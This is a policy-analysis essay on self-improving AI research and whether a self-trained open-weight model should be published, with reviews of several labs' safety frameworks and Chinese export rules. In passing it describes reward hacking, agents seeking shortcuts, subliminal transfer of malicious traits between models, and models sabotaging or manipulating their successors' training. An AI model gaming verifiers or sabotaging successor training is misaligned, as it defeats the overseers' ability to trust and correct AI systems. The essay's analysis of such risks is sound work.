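Researchers' own work must have sped up by more than the models' progress did. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling to estimate by how much. Model capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. The figure rises to perhaps ten as easy ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but such reports are poor evidence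 because people are bad at judging how long a task would have taken them without help.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, uses a different method to calculate a lower bound. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this increase, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

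OpenAI has published less about its overall pace. Its index of self-improvement skills, introduced in July, covers repairing research systems, tuning training recipes, running experiments and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. 虎嗅网 warns against reading these figures as pass rates or as progress towards full self-improvement, since OpenAI hasn't published the questions or the formula. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

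AI does worse when judgement matters more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's tests of public models. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation closely resembles designing a training environment, which is the job Z.ai wants to give its models. Z.ai's version is easier because its agents adapt real work into tasks that a program can check, but METR's result is still a reason to doubt that engineers will soon leave the process.

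*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on 45 problems in AI research. Each model started from a working solution and had up to 12 H100-hours to improve it. Its score was the share of the gap it closed between that solution's score and the theoretical best. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training. Agents often gave up early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. The theoretical best is sometimes out of reach, so even a perfect researcher wouldn't score 100%. Still, the weak pre-training results suggest that someone who downloaded a model to build a new base model would need a lot of human help.

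Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic got the five highest scores on that test. Open-weight models have done respectably on narrower research tasks, such as post-training other models or competing in old data-science contests. These results are much better evidence that a published model can speed up a competent team than that it could replace one.

### Whether the loop strengthens itself

For a loop to strengthen itself, each gain has to bring a larger gain later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition for this. Suppose a laboratory's methods become 1% more efficient, while its staff and chips stay the same. The change affects further discoveries in two ways. It makes new ideas harder or easier to find, an effect they write as one number, a. It also makes the model more capable by b%, and each 1% of extra capability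 raises the rate of discovery by c%. The loop strengthens itself if

a + b × c > 1

With the invented values a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = 0.4, the total is 0.82, so progress would gradually slow unless the laboratory added staff or chips. If models became twice as useful in research, c would be 0.8 and the total 1.14, and progress would accelerate even without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether this condition is met, measuring capability with an index from Epoch AI. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, one extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, so the condition did not seem to be met when they wrote in September. They say this effect has been growing, and that their estimate of it is very uncertain.

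METR's finding that the pace of progress doubled doesn't settle whether models are speeding up the development of their successors, because Anthropic's inputs changed. A new method can also speed up progress without models helping to build their successors. For example, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models.

Nobody has publicly shown a self-reinforcing loop, in China or elsewhere. Anthropic's own timeline dates "Closing the loop" to "20XX?". But METR's work makes it plausible that such a loop could begin during the period when Z.ai plans to release GLM-6.0 and its successors.

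Publication could matter even if no single laboratory has such a loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the feedback with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. With a = 1.5, χ = 0.5 and σ = 1, for example, R is 0.75 and gains fade. If better verifiers raised χ to 0.8, R would be 1.2 and gains would grow.

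When laboratories learn from each other, the ratio of each further gain to the one before it can exceed 1 for the group even if it is below 1 for each laboratory alone. Suppose a gain at either of two identical laboratories leads to a further gain 0.8 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.1 times as large at the other. The combined ratio is 0.9, so gains fade. If both began publishing their weights and the 0.1 rose to 0.3, the combined ratio would be 1.1 and gains would grow. A developer that examined only its own ratio would miss this growth.

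These numbers are invented, and no one has measured the real ones. Laboratories also learn from each other through papers, departing staff and paid access to each other's models, so publishing weights might add little. Another laboratory can use what publication adds only if it has the chips. But Burtsev's model weakens Gold's argument for publication, which is that he hopes making companies publish would slow the race by cutting their income. In the model, less money slows progress without changing whether gains grow or fade, while more sharing can turn fading gains into growing ones.

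### Flaws that pass from model to model

In their 2025 experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues tested a harmful trait as well as the liking for owls. They trained a model on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and then had it write number sequences. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy gave harmful answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for copies trained on numbers from harmless models.

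The shared starting point seems to explain this. Cloud and colleagues proved that when two models start from the same weights, a small enough step of training the second on the first's output cannot move the second away from the first, whatever the output is about. Normally the step moves the second model closer to the first, which can transfer traits that nobody meant to pass on.

Later findings differ on how serious the problem is. Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), traced most of the effect to a small number of tokens where models with different preferences would have written something different. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. These results are more reassuring than Gisler and colleagues' results with paraphrased text.

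Most of these experiments test a single transfer, but Z.ai plans a series. If each generation passed on 60% of a trait, about 22% would remain after three transfers. If each generation strengthened it by 20%, the trait would be about 1.7 times as strong as it was originally. Hidden signals in text seem likely to fade, since new data dilutes them. A faulty verifier is more worrying, because reinforcement learning rewards the same flaw in every generation trained with that verifier. A model that has learned to exploit a faulty verifier may also write lenient ones for its successor.

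Publishing the weights gives a flaw more ways to spread. Models fine-tuned from GLM-6.0 would share its starting point, so they would be the most susceptible to hidden traits in its output. A model with a different starting point would probably pick up only visible faults, such as wrong answers and badly designed tests.

Z.ai could stop hidden traits from passing between generations by starting each one from new random weights, but that means repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage. A cheaper precaution is to have another company's model write or check some of the data, since a model with different origins is unlikely to carry the same hidden trait. Publishing weights makes the problem worse, but it also makes this precaution easier because developers can use each other's models. Neither precaution removes visible faults, which still require human inspection and tests that the models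 did not write.

### What users add after release

People keep improving the harness, the software around a model, after the model's weights are published. In the tests of how well agents post-train other models, a better harness alone raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 61%. If a developer had set its limit for publication between the two scores and tested only with the plain harness, it would have approved a model that exceeds the limit with the better one.

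With published weights, well-equipped users could also have a model make itself cheaper to run on their own machines. At OpenAI, GPT-5.6 redistributed requests between machines, rewrote low-level chip routines and ran hundreds of experiments on a smaller model that speeds up its answers. *GPT-5.6自己优化自己实锤了，新的左脚踩右脚已经出现* (henry, 2026) reports that these changes together cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. The same budget then covers 25% more work. People at OpenAI set the goals and approved the changes.

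Every open model has this problem, but it is probably larger for a self-trained one. Somebody who wants a better harness for a chemistry model has to build it or find a programmer, whereas GLM-6.0 could write, test and improve its own, as the agents in HarnessPro did for other GLM models. The skill that makes a model useful in AI research therefore also makes its release-day score out of date.

A developer can address this by testing with the best available harness and leaving a margin for later improvements. Strong models may also gain less from better harnesses, since the better harness raised GPT-5.4's score by only 16%, though that is a single comparison. Better harnesses also help defenders and improve closed models, so not all of a later gain in GLM-6.0's ability would be extra danger.

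Z.ai could estimate the margin by retesting GLM-5.2, which has been public since June 2026, with today's best harnesses and measuring how far its scores have risen since release. If they had risen by 50% in six months, the company could ask whether GLM-6.0 would still be safe to publish if its scores also rose by 50%. This method would not reveal a sudden jump from a new technique, and a closed developer could at least respond to such a jump by restricting access.

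### Spreading a flaw and finding it

Publishing a flawed model also gives many more people a chance to notice the flaw. If 50 outside researchers each had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Three invited evaluators with a 20% chance each would find it about 49% of the time. Real researchers tend to use the same methods, so their chances are not independent and 92% is too optimistic. But the comparison is a fair reason to want more testers than Z.ai would choose.

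Finding a fault in a published model helps most if it happens before other laboratories use the model to train their own, which they can do quickly. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and Moonshot opened its service for K3.1 Pro about three months after it published K3. If outsiders needed four months to find a fault in GLM-6.0, a generation of models could already have inherited it. Faster AI research would shorten the time to the next generation, but it's far from certain to shorten the search for faults as much. 虎嗅网 reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed for long.

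Keeping the weights private doesn't stop a flaw from spreading inside the company. Z.ai could train GLM-7 on flawed data from GLM-6.0 without any outsider knowing, and rivals that trained on answers from its paid service could still copy the flaw. Patel's rule that a model must be in public use for 90 days before it helps build its successor would reduce both risks, though some flaws would be found only when researchers could examine the weights. Once the weights are public, Z.ai could promise to wait before training a successor, but it couldn't make anyone else wait.

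### When self-training would itself be a reason to withhold

Two models could have identical scores in hacking, biology and ordinary programming even if engineers built the training environments for one and earlier models built them for the other. If a developer should withhold only the second, the reason has to be something those scores don't measure.

A strong reason to withhold a self-trained model would be that outsiders could use it to build something its developer would refuse to publish. Z.ai could test this by giving two independent teams the same chips, staff and time, with one team using GLM-6.0 and the other using the best model anyone can already download. If the GLM-6.0 team produced a much more dangerous successor, publishing GLM-6.0 would amount to publishing that successor a few months later. If both teams produced similar models, publishing GLM-6.0 would add little to what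 people could already do, regardless of how it was trained. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI research ability, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.

An inherited flaw could also justify withholding a model. If testers found that GLM-6.0 sometimes deceived its users, and Z.ai could not trace the cause in its generated data or train the behaviour away, Z.ai would have little basis for predicting what models trained on GLM-6.0 would do. Engineers would have a better chance of tracing the same fault in a model built by hand, unless Z.ai had kept complete records of which model wrote which data.

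Calling a model "fully self-trained" does not show that either of these conditions holds. The evidence so far suggests that a company with many chips gains a great deal from using AI in research, but it is uncertain how much a downloader with few chips gains. That is a good reason to test a model's research ability before publication, but a weak reason to keep every self-trained model closed. Z.ai could afford the test. Two teams with a hundred runs each would spend about $10 million at the $52,000 a run estimated above, and the company has set aside around $3 billion for a budget that includes self-training.

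## Frameworks for deciding on a release

A test of a model's research ability can stop a dangerous release only if the developer has decided beforehand what result would stop it. Some developers have written such decisions into documents usually called safety frameworks, which name the abilities that could make a model dangerous, set a capability threshold for each, and list what the company must do when a model reaches one. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, counted twelve developers with such a document, none of them Chinese.

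Most of those companies wrote their rules for models they meant to keep closed, so it isn't obvious how the rules would apply to an open one. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of M, a self-trained model that is three months behind the best closed model. M does most of the company's routine AI research, such as writing training code, building environments and running experiments, while people choose the research questions and approve each training run. With M's help, the company's models improve 1.6 times as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work.

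The example also assumes that M knows little biology and is mediocre at hacking, so that only its research ability is in question. A real model this close to the frontier would probably be good at both. Anthropic has applied its protections against biological weapons since Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, so under most Western frameworks a real M might fail because of its knowledge of biology before anyone assessed its research ability.

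### Research on degrees of openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, describes release as a scale of six levels rather than a choice between open and closed. At the most closed level, only the developer can use the model. The next levels are staged release, access through a website, access through an API, downloadable weights, and full openness, which includes the training data and code. Each step toward openness lets more people study the model but gives the developer less control over it.

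The company could also release different parts of M at different levels. For example, it could offer M only through an API but publish the verifiers that scored it in training, so that outsiders could check the verifiers for faults without getting M as a free research assistant. Solaiman's scale lists the options but has no rule for choosing one.

Seger and colleagues argued the same year that some highly capable models might be too risky to open-source. They wanted developers to assess what a model could do after people modified it, as well as what it could do at release. Under their approach, M's company would probably start with a paid service and give selected researchers deeper access. It would publish the weights only if M still couldn't help build something dangerous after determined people had retrained it. The paper doesn't set a threshold for how capable a model must be to be too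 dangerous to publish.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published a six-step procedure in 2024 for estimating marginal risk. The first step is to name a specific threat, including who would do what with the model. For M, the threat might be a government laboratory with 10,000 chips and few experts that wants to train a powerful hacking model. The assessor then asks how serious the threat already is without M, since the laboratory could use older open models or pay for a better closed one. Third, the assessor considers existing defences, such as chip controls and checks on the customers of cloud companies. The fourth step is to look for evidence that M makes the threat worse, the fifth is to judge how easily defenders could adapt, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

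Someone assessing M would get stuck at the fourth step, because nobody has compared two similar teams building a model, one with M and one without. The procedure works well for fraudulent emails, where people know the crime and the defences. For M, the earlier steps are difficult too, because the danger lies mostly in a successor that doesn't exist yet, and it is hard to list defences against abilities nobody has seen.

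### OpenAI's levels for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement because it could "create new challenges for human control of AI systems". It also tracks hacking and biological and chemical threats. The second version, from April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each researcher would have in 2024.

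Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. Another would be OpenAI producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024, or about four weeks by its estimate, for several months.

M's speed-up of 1.6 is far short of the 5 that would be the second sign of Critical. M could well be High, because much of a research engineer's job is writing training code and running experiments, and M does most of that. At High, OpenAI must protect the weights from theft to a set standard. It can't do that if anyone can download them, so it could sell access to M but couldn't publish it. At Critical, OpenAI would have to stop developing the model until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

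However, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. A Chinese company that published M could therefore make it easier for OpenAI to publish a similar model.

OpenAI reports a possible problem before it has proof. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had rated High for hacking. When a later model's test results were worse, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. If M's company took the same approach, it would have to show that M was below High, which would be difficult for a model that already does most of the routine work.

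Outsiders would have little part in that judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named two outside evaluators for biology and three for hacking but none for self-improvement. It also objects that the framework doesn't define a "superhuman research-scientist" or the safeguards that Critical would require. Both objections are fair. M might already be superhuman at tuning a training run but very poor at choosing what to study, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether it meets the description.

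### Anthropic's measure of progress

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the threshold for automated AI research can be reached in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is for the company's models to improve at least twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI, and at least twice as fast as their best pace over three or more generations without that help. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

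Anthropic's doubling threshold applies to the pace of progress, so reaching it takes much more than twice a normal year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Twice the pace means two such years of progress in one, or a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. At M's pace of 1.6, the gain would be 9^1.6, or about 34 times, which is below the threshold. M also falls short on replacing the whole research staff, because people still choose the questions.

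The threshold is poorly suited to decisions about publishing because it measures only the developer's own rate of progress. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose a chip shortage halved a Chinese company's rate of progress, but its models' research work doubled it again. The company's pace would be unchanged, so by Anthropic's definition it would be below the threshold. But if it published the models, a laboratory with plenty of chips could use them to progress much faster than before.

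M would have come closer to a threshold that Anthropic's policy included until February 2026. This threshold, called AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to identify in writing the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but admitted that ruling out AI R&D-4 was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewritten policy has no threshold for entry-level research, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds.

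Another part of the current policy fits M much better. It covers AI systems with enough access, independence and ability to deceive to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's main example is models that are widely used inside an AI company and have "the opportunity to manipulate how their successor systems are trained". M has that opportunity because it builds the environments in which its successor will learn, but its ability to deceive would need testing.

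According to the policy, a developer in this position should argue that its AI won't commit such sabotage. It can point to code review, limits on the AI's access, and monitoring of its work. M's company can arrange all of these internally, but they don't come with a downloaded copy of M. After publication, the argument would have to be that M is either unable or not inclined to sabotage, and further training can change both.

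### What Anthropic requires at the threshold

In the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, it recommends that a developer show that no user, even a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

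Publishing the weights would make that security pointless. The developer could then satisfy the recommendation only by showing that the model was harmless in anybody's hands. That would be very difficult for a model that can do the work of a top research team, so the recommendation would rule out publishing almost any model at the threshold.

But Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about these recommendations. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others went on without any, the least careful developers would set the pace. That leaves a list of company plans, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the goals in a public roadmap.

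Some of the plans would make just as much sense for a company that publishes its weights. Anthropic intends to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. M's company could do the same, and a record of where M's training data came from would help when somebody found a fault. It could also examine M's inclinations before release and have an outside expert with no financial interest in the company review the results. Anthropic's plans to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers and to find weaknesses in its service's safeguards would not help people running a downloaded copy.

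A company that wanted to publish M because similar models were already available could borrow another of Anthropic's rules. If the industry as a whole poses a high risk and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must say how its models compare with competitors', what the benefits are and what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky. A rule like this would allow M's company to publish, but the company would have to be open about its reasoning and the risk.

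Publishing M could also affect what Anthropic does. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. The more M helps other laboratories catch up, the less often this promise will apply.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares successive versions of the filing. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently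 meet" the threshold.

In the 9 November system card, the report that accompanied Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that this statement and the one in the filing can both be true, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that they posed little catastrophic risk. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Cotra, who saw only the public evidence, concluded in early November that Anthropic already had.

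These figures are so close that the result depends on choices about the baseline, on which reasonable people differ. A decision based on forecasts is even harder to check. The material that METR had to leave out of its public assessment included forecasts for future models, and the filing doesn't identify which models Anthropic has in mind or how much acceleration it expects. But waiting for proof also has a drawback, because by the time benchmark scores reveal an acceleration, the company has already done the research that caused it.

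An open developer that adopted this rule would have trouble applying it. If its pace of research had doubled but none of its current models met the threshold alone, it couldn't use the rule to decide which weights to hold back. A current model, M, may be less dangerous than the successor it is helping to build. But once M is public, others can use it to build something similar to that successor, so a forecast that the successor will meet the threshold is a reason to examine M more closely.

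Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. The policy doesn't list a pause among its measures for this stage.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has thresholds for AI research, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the lower level once people had used it to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. It reached the higher level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. By those definitions, M would be below both, although at 1.6 it isn't far from the lower one.

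Google DeepMind recommends progressively stronger protection against theft of the weights at these levels. One reason it gave in an earlier version, from February 2025, was that unrestricted access to such a model could help even a careless developer build much more powerful ones. That reasoning applies directly to publication, and a company that accepted it could hardly publish a model at either level.

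M's company might be close enough to the lower level to act early. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added less severe thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. In the part on AI research and misalignment, the new level concerns a model's stealth and situational awareness, while AI research itself has only the critical levels. No threshold therefore covers a model that does most of the routine research work but hasn't yet doubled anybody's pace.

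Google also decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes the new levels and a stricter security standard as improvements but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

Meta wrote its first framework in February 2025, while it was still publishing its Llama models, so the rules had to work for open weights. Meta would stop developing a model that could enable any of a list of catastrophic outcomes that nobody could bring about with existing tools. If a model gave significant help toward such an outcome but not enough to make it possible, Meta would keep the model internal until safeguards had reduced the risk. It could release models that gave less help than that.

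These rules are simple and, unlike a requirement to secure the weights, can allow an open release. But the outcomes on Meta's list concerned cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. M is poor at both, so Meta could have published it under these rules, no matter how much AI research M did. The rules were written for what a model itself enables, so an assessor would have to stretch them to object that M could help somebody train a model that was good at both.

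On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced that document with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it called significantly updated and more rigorous (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). It launched Muse Spark at the same time and kept the model closed. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta hopes to open-source future versions, and that an unnamed executive conceded Muse Spark was behind its rivals in some respects. If so, fear of publishing an unusually dangerous model is probably not Meta's only reason for keeping it closed.

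### The framework from Shanghai

Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the most developed Chinese framework in July 2025. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework takes a developer through six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. It is based on the principle that safety should advance as fast as capability, called the AI-45° Law after the diagonal on a graph of the two.

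The analysis combines three factors: the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. The result falls into one of three zones. Green allows routine use with continued monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk judged intolerable.

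Shanghai AI Laboratory applied this method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested leading models in seven areas, including uncontrolled autonomous AI research. None of the models crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for AI research. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February and kept uncontrolled AI research as one of five areas. They focused on how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, a danger that also applies to a self-trained line of models.

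Those results are weak evidence about M, which does far more research than any model from 2025. M's rating depends largely on how an assessor interprets the word "uncontrolled". While M works in its developer's offices, people approve each training run, and an assessor could reasonably put it in the green zone. Publication changes two of the framework's three factors. The environment becomes any computer with enough memory, and the source of a threat could be anyone who owns or rents one. The developer can then control only the third factor, M's ability, which it sets before release.

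M would probably belong in the yellow zone on those terms. Its company could still offer it as a service with limits on use, but publishing the weights wouldn't count as controlled deployment. Built-in safeguards wouldn't solve this, because people who run the model themselves can remove them. Even a green rating calls for monitoring, which for published weights would mean relying on hosts, researchers and police to report what they see.

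On this reading, the Chinese framework is stricter about M than Anthropic's company plans, and its warning comes earlier than Google DeepMind's levels for AI research. But it is voluntary, and neither Shanghai AI Laboratory nor Concordia AI can stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing anything.

### What Chinese companies have promised

Z.ai, then known internationally as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what they would do if a model came close to one. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

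Z.ai was still missing from METR's list of companies with published frameworks well after that deadline. This weakens the pledge considerably, because the promise not to deploy depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. Z.ai could publish M and still comply if it set no threshold for AI research, or a very high one. The pledge's security commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, which M's would no longer be once published, so releasing them openly would not count as a security failure.

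Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic AI safety commitments in December 2024, organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their safety work, and support research on frontier risks. The commitments contain no thresholds, so M's company could keep all of them and still publish M. Critics could cite the commitments if a company released a model without testing it.

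The companies' practice adds a little to these promises. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks but didn't say what test result would have stopped the release, so the delay gives M's company no rule to follow.

Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills so that the model wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. This standard is more useful because outsiders can check it. Applied to research ability, it would stop M's company from publishing M if M were better than every open model at building its successor. M might well be better, since it is three months behind the closed frontier. The company would then have to weaken M or wait. But Moonshot announced the limit only for hacking, and only for one model.

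DeepSeek included a long safety evaluation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, found that an external filter improved it considerably, and recommended that anyone running R1 add something similar. This advice is helpful to honest hosts, but it isn't a rule for deciding whether to publish a model. The evaluation also tested for harmful answers, while the concern with M is what it could help somebody build.

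Alibaba has kept its largest Qwen models closed, apparently for commercial reasons. If M belonged to Alibaba, the company might decide against releasing it for the same reasons before it considered safety.

### Verdicts on the invented case

The entry for Meta uses its 2025 rules, and the one for Google DeepMind uses its thresholds from September 2025.

| Framework | Verdict on publishing M | Gap |
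|---|---|---|
| Solaiman | None; offers six levels of access | No rule for choosing a level |
| Seger and colleagues | Begin with limited access, then test retrained versions | No fixed limit on ability |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues | Undecided until somebody measures what M adds | Hard to apply to a successor that doesn't exist |
| OpenAI | Probably no, because M is likely to be High | May relax if a rival publishes first |
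| Anthropic | Not ruled out by the research threshold, but M may need a case against sabotage | Measures the developer's pace, not the downloader's |
| Google DeepMind | Not ruled out, since M is below both levels | No earlier threshold for AI research |
| Meta | Yes | AI research not covered |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Probably no, because yellow requires controlled deployment | Voluntary |
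| Seoul commitments | Depends on the signatory's own thresholds | Z.ai missed the deadline for publishing any |
| Chinese industry commitments | Yes, after testing | No thresholds |

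## What governments allow and forbid

Z.ai would break no law by ignoring every safety framework its competitors have written, but governments have legal powers over the release and use of its models. The Chinese government can forbid a company in China to publish weights. The US government can penalise Americans who host or use them, and the European Union can fine a developer that puts a high-risk model on the European market without assessing it. None of the three can delete copies that people already have, so their power is greatest before a release, when Z.ai answers mainly to the Chinese government.

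### Openness and control in Beijing

In July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered both open and closed models, according to ChinaTechNews (*China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models*, 2026). The limits might apply only to future models or never take effect. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, says officials might also treat the theft or leak of a company's model technology as an offence under the National Security Law of 2015.

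The US government had just done something similar to an American developer, imposing controls on Anthropic's models on 12 June and removing them by 9 July. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published that day by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compares the two cases. The comparison works only for closed models, because any Chinese limit on an open model has to come before publication.

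In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity" to promote open-source AI, according to The Wire China (2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who researches Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees with observers who thought the speech settled the question. Openness was the first of four views on AI that Xi offered. The second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

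Other researchers had also doubted that Beijing's support would last. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the state had played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open models, but they saw no guarantee that its support would continue. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

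### The export rules of October

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

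An account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained the AI entries a few days later, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The limits apply to large models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten in ability. The draft also bans exports of models trained on "core data", a category that Chinese law reserves for data vital to national security or the economy, and restricts models trained on the less sensitive "important data", whatever their size.

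Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the size limit, although its pre-training probably used less than a fifth of the computing specified in the first limit. GLM-5.3 is far below both limits, so its status would depend on the ranking. Z.ai's next model will be larger and could well qualify. The criteria don't include how much of a model's training was done by earlier models.

For a developer that publishes its weights, a restriction means less than it seems to. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained that companies open-sourcing AI technology would get an automatic licence and could export more or less as soon as they filed. The treatment depends on how the technology leaves China:

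| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
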